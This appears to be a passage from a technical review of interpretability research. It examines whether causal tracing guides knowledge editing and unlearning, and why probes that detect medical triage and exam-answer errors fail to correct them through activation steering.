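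MEMIT, the successor to ROME, spreads each edit over several MLP layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEMIT handles about 100 times as many edits as other methods. Both ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing, averaged over many facts, to choose which layers to edit. This seemed justified because ROME edits carried over best to reworded prompts when Meng and colleagues made them in the middle layers, near the layers that tracing had identified.

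### Testing the link fact by fact

Average results for tracing and editing can peak in the same region even if the two are unrelated for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it could complete correctly. For many of these facts, tracing effects peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT normally edit this model.

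Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine layers. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible. For example, an edit that raises this probability from 0.20 to 0.80 scores 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

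They then regressed rewrite scores on the choice of layer, with and without the tracing effect. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which is a reason for caution because it left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also holds for reworded prompts, where there was more variation to explain. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success on these prompts, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Looking only at the 74 facts for which tracing pointed to a few layers did not help either.

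Inserting a false fact may be the wrong way to test causal tracing, since tracing measures how the model recalls a true one. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, including erasing the true answer and making it more probable. The closest to causal tracing was "fact forcing", where they added the same noise to the subject and edited the weights so that the model still gave the right answer. They tested each of the five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table shows some of the results as shares of the variance in rewrite scores.

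| Task | Editing method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% | 0.1 points |
| Insert a false fact | MEMIT | 67.7% | 67.8% | 0.1 points |
| Erase a fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% | 0.3 points |
| Strengthen a fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 38.3% | 39.3% | 1.0 points |
| Fact forcing | ROME | 42.2% | 42.5% | 0.3 points |
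| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% | 3.2 points |

Tracing added 3.2 points for fact forcing, the most in any of the 20 combinations. Hase and colleagues attribute this stronger link to the noisy input, because the link was weaker for strengthening a fact, which has the same target answer but no noise. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

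### Why both findings can be true

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a change at one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Suppose the model answers Seattle if the sum of the layers' contributions is positive and Paris if it is negative. Normally layer 15 adds 5 and the other layers add nothing, so tracing correctly points to layer 15. If an edit makes layer 6 add −8 while layer 15 still adds 5, the total becomes −3 and the model answers Paris.

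Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold a given fact. This remains a hypothesis, but Hase and colleagues note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

Causal tracing still has some use despite their result. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But the result undermines a common way of confirming a location, which is to edit the model there and see whether its behavior changes. By that test, nearly every layer of GPT-J would count as the place where it stores a fact. A fairer test would be to also make the same edit elsewhere and check that it works less well.

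### Choosing a layer since 2023

Many researchers still use causal tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to pick a band of layers in each of six models. It also finds that training a model to follow instructions can move the tracing peak, as in Qwen3, where it moves from layer 8 to layer 14. The wording of the prompt can also matter. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three prompts that should all lead a model from the Eiffel Tower to Paris. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that tracing a fact through one prompt is an unreliable way to choose a single layer.

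Choosing a layer separately for each fact may not be necessary. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried editing each fact at every layer in three models, and compared the best layer for each fact with one fixed layer for all facts. On a standard set of questions in LLaMA2-7B, rewrite accuracy was 96.7% with the fixed layer and 96.9% with the best layer per fact. The gap was larger for biographies in Gemma3-12B, at 85.4% against 93.0%, but the fixed layer still did better than the layer chosen by tracing, which reached 68.2%.

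The best fixed layer differed between models but varied little between datasets, so a developer can find it by making trial edits on a small sample. Datta and colleagues also propose a shortcut that compares the gradients for the old and new answers and runs at least 30 times faster than trying every layer. Layers chosen this way generally outperformed those chosen by tracing, which outperformed random ones. Tracing therefore gives some information about which layers are good to edit, although trial edits are a more direct test.

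How well tracing predicts where edits will succeed depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked in many layers where tracing effects were weak. Two other methods of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream does not come from a flaw specific to tracing. A sensible compromise is to use tracing to suggest candidate layers and then test them, as *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does by comparing eight bands of layers on the same 1,000 facts.

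### When location matters more: erasing knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, such as someone's phone number, so it has to meet a stricter standard than editing. An edit that only outweighs the original fact, as in the example with layers 6 and 15, may leave that fact recoverable. The evidence that intervening in the right place helps is stronger for unlearning than for editing.

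In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that causal tracing tends to find the components that turn a fact into an answer instead of those that look it up. They worked with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the athlete's sport and chose the MLP layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers so that the model would give a false sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by tracing, random components of equal total size, and the whole model.

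The differences appeared when Guo and colleagues changed the format to multiple choice. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully, beating the alternatives by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answer. They next retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at components chosen by tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers.

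This is a real but narrow advantage for localized editing. The relearning test was informative for only one of the tasks, and when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in a given sport, such as basketball, most choices of components worked about equally well. The results also support Hase and colleagues' doubts about tracing, since editing components chosen by tracing was often no better than editing the whole model. Probes, combined with an account of how recall works in stages, were a better guide to which components to edit.

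In most models nobody knows where a fact is stored, so a localized edit might have failed because it targeted the wrong weights. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by storing facts in known weights. The researchers trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They could then use AUROC to measure whether an unlearning method changed the right weights.

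Existing methods scored close to 0.5, no better than changing weights at random. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515 in the smaller model, while an informed method, given the weights to change, scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the email addresses almost as well. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on other people's details and asked up to 200 times for the erased details. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licenses. Ordinary training may spread facts much more widely than this setup did, leaving no small set of weights to target.

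Other recent work finds that even an accurate location can be a poor guide to where to intervene. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, report from controlled experiments that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of parameters. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted facts through known parts of a model. Their score for locating the facts reached an AUROC of 0.981, but the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Always using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, would have been the better choice for 35.

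The best parameters to change also depend on the unlearning method. Qian and colleagues chose equally large sets of parameters for two closely related methods, and the sets shared only about a quarter of their members. They therefore rank parameters by the predicted effect of the actual update, minus a penalty for damage to other behavior. Their findings are compatible with the results from planted personal details, because they scored the trade-off between forgetting and collateral damage, whereas the main advantage of precise edits in *LACUNA* was that the erased facts were harder to recover.

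### Side effects of editing

Editing a fact should change some other answers too. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce such changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt did best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance falls further on questions that require more reasoning steps. Even the reverse of a fact needs its own edit. MEMIT, for example, has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

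Edits can also fail to carry over to a different format. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts phrased as questions, such as who designed a certain villa. When they rephrased the facts as sentences to complete, the model missed the correct answer about 70% of the time.

In their main experiment, they made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and repeated this with four different sets of facts. Almost every new edit succeeded at first, but the models gradually lost earlier edits, gave more wrong answers about similar subjects and got worse at ordinary language tasks such as judging sentiment. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model almost unusable. Such edits changed the edited layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal edits did.

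Later methods address part of this. R-ROME, a 2024 revision of ROME, reduces the instability by using the averaged key throughout the update formula. AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts each change to directions that should leave a chosen set of other facts unchanged. In Boglioni and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit kept the model's general abilities almost intact but was the least effective at making it forget. At stronger settings, AlphaEdit suppressed the personal details it was supposed to keep almost as much as those it was supposed to remove.

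The best layer to edit also depends partly on which side effects a developer most wants to avoid. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, for instance by making it treat an island as a university campus. Editing later layers generally caused less of this disturbance, but editing earlier layers scored better on most of their other measures.

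## Correcting medical errors that a probe can detect

Edits to single facts usually work, but errors in medical judgment have been harder to correct. In two studies from 2026, researchers could detect hazards or likely mistakes from a model's activations, but steering barely improved the model's answers. The study with an almost perfect probe tested steering loosely, while the one that tested steering much more carefully had a mediocre probe.

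### Four attempts to correct a triage model

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied triage, the task of deciding whether a patient's message calls for urgent action. Half of the 400 cases were short descriptions that a physician wrote for the study, with hazards ranging from anaphylaxis to dangerous drug interactions. The other half were real, anonymized messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged every case, labeling 144 as hazards and 256 as benign.

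The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Its written replies flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%, and raised false alarms on 40 benign cases. A linear probe on its layer-23 activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982 in five-fold cross-validation. Basu and colleagues call this difference a "knowledge-action gap" and tried to close it in four ways.

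One method used a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that an experimenter can set by hand. For each case, the researchers set the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard to chosen values. For another method, they trained an SAE on layer 14 of Qwen and held its 20 most hazard-related features at their average level for detected hazards, or at twice that level.

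The other two methods added a vector to Qwen's residual stream. In both, the vector was the difference between the mean activations for hazards that Qwen flagged and for hazards that it missed, scaled to length 1. The paper calls one method activation patching and the other a "truthfulness separator vector", but they differ only in the layer (22 or 23) and the strengths tested. In the table, "corrected" counts missed hazards that the model flagged after the edit, and "disrupted" counts flagged hazards that it then missed. The rows for concept steering cover only the physician-written cases.

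| Method and setting | Corrected | Disrupted | Net | Random control: corrected, disrupted | Random control: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 | 26, 29 | −3 |
| Concepts set to a high natural level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 | none | none |
| SAE features, both levels | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 | none | none |
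| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 | none | none |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 | 7, 7 | 0 |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 5 | not given | not given | +10 | 3, 9 | −6 |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 | none | none |

The best result, at strength 10, left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. It also lacks a control, because the random-direction run at that strength exceeded the computing budget. At strength 5, though, the vector increased the number of hazards detected by 10, while a random direction reduced it by 6, so the vector probably does more than disturb the model.

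### What the triage probe detected

The AUROC of 0.982 looks less impressive once one knows where the cases came from. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. The two kinds of text probably differ in style. Suppose a probe detected only the source, scoring every physician-written case 1 and every real message 0. Take a random hazard and a random benign case. The probe ranks them correctly if the hazard is physician-written and the benign case is real, and it ties if both come from the same source. A tie counts as half:

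$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256} + \frac12\left(\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{68}{256} + \frac{12}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

A probe with no medical information could therefore reach 0.83 on this dataset. Scoring the probe within each source would address this, but Basu and colleagues do not report those scores.

A rough check of the layer-23 probe's accuracy shows that it must have used something besides the source of each case. The probe was 96.25% accurate, which is 15 errors in 400 cases. A rule based only on source, which called every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign, would misclassify 80 cases: the 68 benign cases that the physician wrote and the 12 hazards among the real messages. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors fell among those 80 cases, it still got 65 of them right.

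The probe may have used little more than vocabulary. Its input was the average of the activations over all tokens of the prompt, and its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, the first of 28 layers. Later layers raised it by less than 0.02. An average at layer 0 is close to a summary of which words occur in the text. A message that mentions an overdose or trouble breathing is more likely to be a hazard, and a simple word-based classifier could learn that from labeled examples.

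Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text would help settle this. *False Sense of Security* (2025) made that comparison for malicious requests and found that classifiers based on short word sequences nearly matched the probes. However, results vary with the dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used XSTest, which has alarming words in both its safe and unsafe requests. The best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931.

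The reported gap of 53 percentage points is also problematic because it compares two different quantities. Basu and colleagues subtracted the model's sensitivity, 0.451, from the probe's AUROC, 0.982, but sensitivity is calculated only from hazardous cases. Treating the model's replies as yes-or-no scores gives an AUROC equal to the average of the share of hazards flagged and the share of benign cases left alone, or (0.451 + 0.844)/2 ≈ 0.65. The gap on this scale is about 0.33. The probe also had an advantage over the model because it learned from the physicians' labels on 320 cases before each test.

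Many of the model's apparent errors were also scoring mistakes. Basu and colleagues scored replies by looking for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the model often addressed the care coordinator and recommended contacting the patient's provider. A refined list of phrases raised the measured sensitivity from 45% to 73% and cut the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39. They argue that the original scoring does not bias their estimates of steering, because they applied it equally with and without steering. But they also used it to sort cases into "flagged" and "missed" when they built the steering vectors. About half of the "missed" replies did recommend action, so the vectors may partly capture a difference in phrasing.

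### How much the failed corrections show

The concept steering results could be mostly noise. The best fixed setting was to switch the hazard concepts *off*, which makes little sense if those concepts help the model recognize hazards. Switching off random concepts also corrected more errors.

Chance variation in the replies may explain both results. Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline replies randomly and mention deterministic replies only for the two vector methods. If the concept-steering replies were random too, some would have changed without any edit. Steerling flagged 36% of the physician-written hazards. Redrawing every reply at that rate would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and disrupt about 30 of the 47 detections, close to the random control's 26 and 29. A real rerun would change fewer replies because some hazards are easier to detect than others. A second unedited run would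 have been a useful control.

The null result for the SAE is weak evidence against SAEs in general. The researchers trained theirs on only 62,662 activations from these 400 cases, while training sets for SAEs on models of this size can run to hundreds of millions of activations. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, so the decomposition was not very sparse, and there is little reason to think its features isolated meaningful concepts.

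The zeros are suspicious because the method replaces the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change at least a few answers whatever the features. Yet the hazard features, the doubled hazard features and the random features all changed no answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the vector methods also edited one layer at a time and did change answers. A programming fault that kept the edit from reaching the model would produce the same zeros. Trying an edit large enough to garble the text could have ruled this out.

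The vector results, by contrast, may be too favorable. The researchers built the vectors from the same 144 hazards on which they tested them. More seriously, they did not report how steering affected the 256 benign cases. An edit that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would correct all 79 misses and disrupt none of the 65 detections, which would be a perfect score in the table above. The net gain of 15 hazards might therefore reflect a general shift toward recommending urgent care, and the reported results don't show how many patients with benign conditions the steered model would send to the emergency room.

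None of the four methods pushed activations along the direction the probe found. The probe separates hazards from benign cases, while the vectors separate flagged hazards from missed ones, and the cosine between the vector and the hazard-versus-benign direction was only 0.50. The study supports the conclusion that none of these four methods, as implemented, is a usable correction for triage errors. It doesn't support the broader claim in its subtitle that mechanistic methods "cannot correct" such errors.

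### Overthinking on medical exam questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested steering more thoroughly, on errors that looked easier to fix. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered each of 10,178 multiple-choice medical exam questions ten times, reasoning in writing before each answer. Liu labeled a wrong answer as "overthinking" if it ran to more than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. Over 99% of wrong attempts were that long, so in practice an overthinking error is a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. Such errors made up 31% of all errors.

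A probe on the activations at the end of the answer could distinguish overthinking from other errors, but not well. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other error". The paper's abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the two classes, but the body gives balanced accuracy as 62.3%. The lower figure fits the per-class results, since the probe correctly classified 34% of overthinking errors and 90% of the rest, an average of about 62%. The abstract's p-value of about $10^{-16}$ is strong evidence that the probe does better than chance, but it doesn't measure how strong the signal is.

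Liu also probed the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Balanced accuracy there was 54.4%, and Liu concludes that the signal arises while the model reasons and does not simply reflect how hard the question is. Liu compares this with the 71.6%, but the comparable figure is 62.3%, so the signal grows by about 8 points during the answer, not 17.

A different probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers, did better, reaching 81.5% accuracy at layer 17. Liu also steered along this probe's direction, a test the triage study did not include.

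Liu tried 29 steering settings on Llama. The settings used differences in means, probe weights, several layers at once, vectors from the end of the question, and combinations of up to five directions. Nearly all the tests used the full set of 1,273 new questions. The table shows some of the 29 settings and two other interventions.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
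| Vector matched to the type of error detected, strength 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| The same at three layers | +0.2 | 0.96 |
| Vector from the end of the question | +1.6 | 0.24 |
| Overthinking probe, layer 17, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.30 |
| Overthinking probe, layer 17, strength 3 | −3.8 | 0.01 |
| Direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 | below 0.001 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction (not steering) | −3.6 | 0.01 |
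| Learned nonlinear correction (not a fixed vector) | +2.8 | 0.025 |

None of the 29 settings produced a significant gain. The abstract says they all had an effect of about zero, but seven significantly reduced accuracy.

Steering failed in these cases even though the edits were strong enough to change many answers. In the three conditions where Liu compared full answers, steering changed between 38% and 56% of them. In the first row of the table, the corrections and the new errors nearly cancelled out. The unsteered model got about 829 questions right and 444 wrong. Steering corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers, or 142, and made 17.4% of the right ones wrong, or 144. If the vector had been fixing the fault that the probe detects, steering should also have helped most on the questions where the probe was most confident, but the correlation between the probe's confidence and the benefit from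 steering was −0.002.

Liu checked the code by using it to steer refusals, which other researchers had already done. On 50 borderline requests, steering in one direction raised refusals from 4 to as many as 9, and steering in the opposite direction had no clear effect. The test was small, but it rules out the kind of programming fault that could explain the SAE zeros in the triage study. Steering also failed on 300 science and mathematics questions and in nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

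Each test was too small to detect a modest gain reliably. But for the main setting, Liu ran an equivalence test with a margin of 2.5 points fixed in advance, and the 90% confidence interval, from −2.4 to +2.0, fell within that margin. This is good evidence that this one vector has no useful effect at this strength. Liu also argues that a true gain of 2.5 points would almost never produce 29 null results, but this is less convincing because the settings reuse the same questions and closely related vectors.

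### The specificity ratio and entanglement

Liu favors entanglement as the reason a readable signal would be useless for steering. The direction that marks overthinking would overlap with directions the model needs to answer medical questions. A probe could still detect overthinking, because it only has to find some combination of numbers that differs between groups. But steering along that direction would also change the directions that overlap with it, so it would correct some answers and spoil others. The two-number model in the first section is a small example, since the edit that flipped its output also switched off its second behavior.

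The main measurement behind this account is a specificity ratio that Liu devised. (It is unrelated to the specificity score of Barez and colleagues, which compares an edit's effects on different behaviors.) Liu divided errors into overthinking, missing knowledge and broken reasoning. Each type $m$ gets a vector of length 1 that points from the average activation for that error toward the average for correct answers. The mean of the three vectors is the shared direction $s$, and the ratio is the part of a vector's squared length that lies outside it:

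$$\text{specificity ratio} = 1 - \frac{(v_m \cdot s)^2}{\lVert s \rVert^2}, \qquad s = \tfrac13\,(v_1 + v_2 + v_3)$$

The average ratio in Llama was 0.119, so about 88% of each vector's squared length lay along a single direction from wrong answers to correct ones. The ratio for the refusal direction was 0.999. Liu therefore suggests that a high ratio might indicate in advance that a direction can steer a model, but stresses that this rests on a comparison of two cases.

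The ratio contains less information than it seems to. If each pair of the three vectors has the same cosine $c$, a little algebra reduces it to

$$\text{specificity ratio} = \tfrac23\,(1 - c)$$

The average cosine in Llama was 0.82, which gives a ratio of 0.12. The ratio therefore measures how similar the three error vectors are to each other. The entanglement account requires that these vectors overlap with the computations that produce correct answers, which the ratio does not measure.

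The comparison with refusal is also uneven, because the shared direction is an average that includes each error vector but not the refusal vector. Even three perpendicular error vectors would therefore score only 0.67, whereas nearly any unrelated direction would score close to 1, including a random one, which would not be a good steering vector. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's ratio fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335. The order stayed the same, but the contrast was much smaller.

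Erasing the overthinking direction at layer 16 gives more direct evidence that the rest of the model uses it. This corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct answers wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. If the rest of the model ignored the direction, erasing it should do no harm. Erasing each of ten random directions on a subset of 300 questions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, and none lowered accuracy as much as erasing the overthinking direction did.

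These random directions are a weak control, however. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions holds on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so erasing it removes almost nothing. A direction along which groups of answers differ probably holds much more. This is the problem of unequal edit sizes that Eftekharizadeh warned about, and a fairer control would erase a direction that carries as much of the activation as the overthinking direction does. The result also depends on the recipe. A variant that adjusts for the spread of activations within each group lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not significant. (The abstract calls the method LEACE, a more elaborate erasure technique that Liu did not test.)

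Liu concedes that the direction may instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning, an explanation that fits equally well. Erasing it would then do harm even without any overlap between two separate signals. A simpler possibility is that reasoning over hundreds of tokens needs different corrections at different points. Whether a model refuses is determined at the start of its reply, so constant steering can be enough. In an exam answer, the same steering acts on every step, including those that needed no correction.

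The learned correction in the last row of the table offers some support for that idea. Liu trained a small neural network to move the activations of overthinking errors toward the average for correct answers, while changing those of correct answers as little as possible. The change it makes depends on the current activation, so it is not a fixed vector. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. This is the only significant gain among the interventions on activations. However, it comes from a single run, and unsteered accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

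Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a different predictor on far more cases. They compared the squared distance between two groups' average activations with the spread inside the groups:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \bar h_+ - \bar h_- \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

Each trace, Tr, is the sum of the variances of a group's activations over all dimensions. Across six models and 38 datasets, this signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, which is how strongly the model's preference shifted as the steering strength rose. Removing differences between datasets lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.74.

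To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a feature. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the difference in means matched that direction (rank correlation 0.91), but not with how much the feature directions overlapped (−0.01). This is only weak evidence against overlap as a general explanation, because the experiment involved no steering. In Liu's data, the spread within each group was two to four times the gap between the averages, so either the ratio or entanglement would have led a researcher to expect little from a fixed vector.

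### The same pattern outside medicine

The failure also occurs outside medical questions and in small models. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can back out of dead ends. By the end of the model's written search, probes predicted whether its final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94.

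They then steered with probe weights, with differences in means, and with vectors optimized directly to make correct answers more likely. On 256 new problems, a difference-in-means vector corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 correct ones, an optimized vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3, and steering with probe weights at all 22 attention heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. The optimized vectors are the most informative because they don't depend on a probe. Their failure suggests that the problem is adding the same vector every time, and that a better way of finding the right direction wouldn't fix it.

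*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar result for invented facts. The study steered seven models, from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along the direction of a probe that detected false answers. It tested six strengths on each model and corrected no answers. The intervention edited only one position in one layer, though, and the paper notes that a more elaborate one might succeed.

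Another possible repair is to copy activations from a correct attempt instead of adding a constant vector. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) blended the activations of a wrong solution with those of a right solution to the same problem. An even blend reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 0%. The blended activations no longer fitted the surrounding text, so the result mainly shows that the edit was destructive and is poor evidence about whether the error signal has a causal role.

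### Using a probe to withhold answers

Decoding alone is enough for abstention, in which the system withholds an answer that is probably wrong or passes it to a person. Liu trained a probe at layer 21 to predict whether a finished answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out answers to the training questions and 0.610 on the 1,273 test questions, where the model also generated its answers with less randomness. On the test questions, the best of five simple uncertainty measures, based on how evenly the model spread probability over possible next tokens, reached 0.569. The probe's 0.041 lead was statistically significant but small.

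When the system withheld the 40% of answers that the probe scored lowest, accuracy rose from 66.8% on all answers to 72.3% on the rest. It withheld about 509 answers, of which about 211 were wrong and 298 were right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and on what happens to the questions left unanswered.

Other ways of spotting unreliable answers did as well as the probe or better. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, although the changed prompt lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points. Measuring agreement among ten attempts gave 0.804. Taking the majority answer raised test accuracy by 7.4 points, more than any steering method, but used ten times as much compute. Voting corrects overthinking errors almost by definition, because they occur on questions that the model usually gets right. The probe has the advantage of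 needing only one attempt and no change to the prompt.

Answer length would have been another easy comparison. For overthinking questions, longer answers were more often wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two kinds of probe scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs. Liu checked that length did not explain the overthinking probe's results, but did not include it among the baselines for abstention.

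The case for such probes is stronger in mathematics. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe on one set of problems and used it to withhold answers on another. The probe beat every baseline, whether it was trained on the easier set and tested on the harder one or the reverse, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

Probes and uncertainty measures also seem to catch different errors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a probe with the entropy of the model's first answer token, a measure of how undecided the model is at that point. The task was to identify questions the model failed in all six attempts. The probe's AUROC was 0.15 higher than entropy's in a LLaMA model, 0.11 higher in a Gemma model, and about the same in a Qwen model. Entropy was better at telling uncertain errors from confident ones. *Entropy Alone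 is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that the two signals complement each other, based on tests of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions.

Basu and colleagues propose a similar role for their triage probe, as an independent monitor that sends suspicious cases to a clinician. If its accuracy held up, it would be more useful than any of their corrections, since it made 15 errors on the 400 cases while the model made 119 in its replies. But a threshold that works on one source of text can fail on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe requests in XSTest but only 19% to 34% of toxic requests that other authors had written.

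Only 12 of the real messages in the triage data were hazards, too few to show whether the probe's performance would drop similarly on real patients. Even if the probe had caught all 12, its true detection rate could be as low as about 76%.

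## Output format and invented entities

The medical studies tested different methods on different errors, so it is hard to tell whether steering failed because of the behavior or the method. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared two behaviors in one small model, Google's Gemma 2-2B-it. The first is wrapping JSON data in code fences (lines of three backticks that mark a block of code), and the second is making up an answer when a question mentions something that doesn't exist. Both are easy to detect from the model's activations. Steering removed the code fences completely but only reduced the made-up answers.

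### Building directions from the output weights

In its last step, the model multiplies the final activation $h$ by a matrix with one row $w_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. If we ignore a normalization step, the product $w_t \cdot h$ is the token's score. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next, so adding $w_t$ to the activation makes token $t$ more likely.

Galeone and colleagues used these rows to build directions without recording any activations. They averaged the rows for tokens that often open one kind of reply, subtracted the average for tokens that open the opposite kind, and scaled the result to length 1. For code fences they needed only one token on each side, because clean JSON starts with a brace:

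$$d_{\text{format}} \propto w_{\text{brace}} - w_{\text{fence}}$$

For invented entities they built one direction to detect the model's uncertainty and another to make it refuse.

| Direction | Tokens it promotes | Tokens it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

They also computed an ordinary difference in means between activations for invented and real entities.

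### Removing code fences

Galeone and colleagues tested the format direction on 32 simple arithmetic questions. When asked for JSON, the unsteered model always added code fences. The researchers then added the direction at layers 20 to 25. Below a strength of 2.5, all the fences remained. At 3.5, they were all gone, and every reply was valid JSON with the right answer. None of 100 random directions of the same length removed the fences, nor did any of 10 directions built from irrelevant token pairs. Projecting activations onto the format direction also separated fenced from unfenced replies, so the same direction can be used for both detection and steering.

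This success is unsurprising given how the direction was built. Layers 20 to 25 are the last six of the model's 26. Adding $\alpha\, d_{\text{format}}$ just before the output raises the brace's score relative to the fence's by $\alpha \lVert w_{\text{brace}} - w_{\text{fence}} \rVert$, so the edit comes close to directly changing the odds of two tokens. Detection in these layers is similarly close to reading which token the model is about to write. A plain instruction not to use fences also worked every time. The experiment is a good check that the steering code works, but weak evidence that finding a behavior inside a model lets researchers control it.

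### Detecting invented entities

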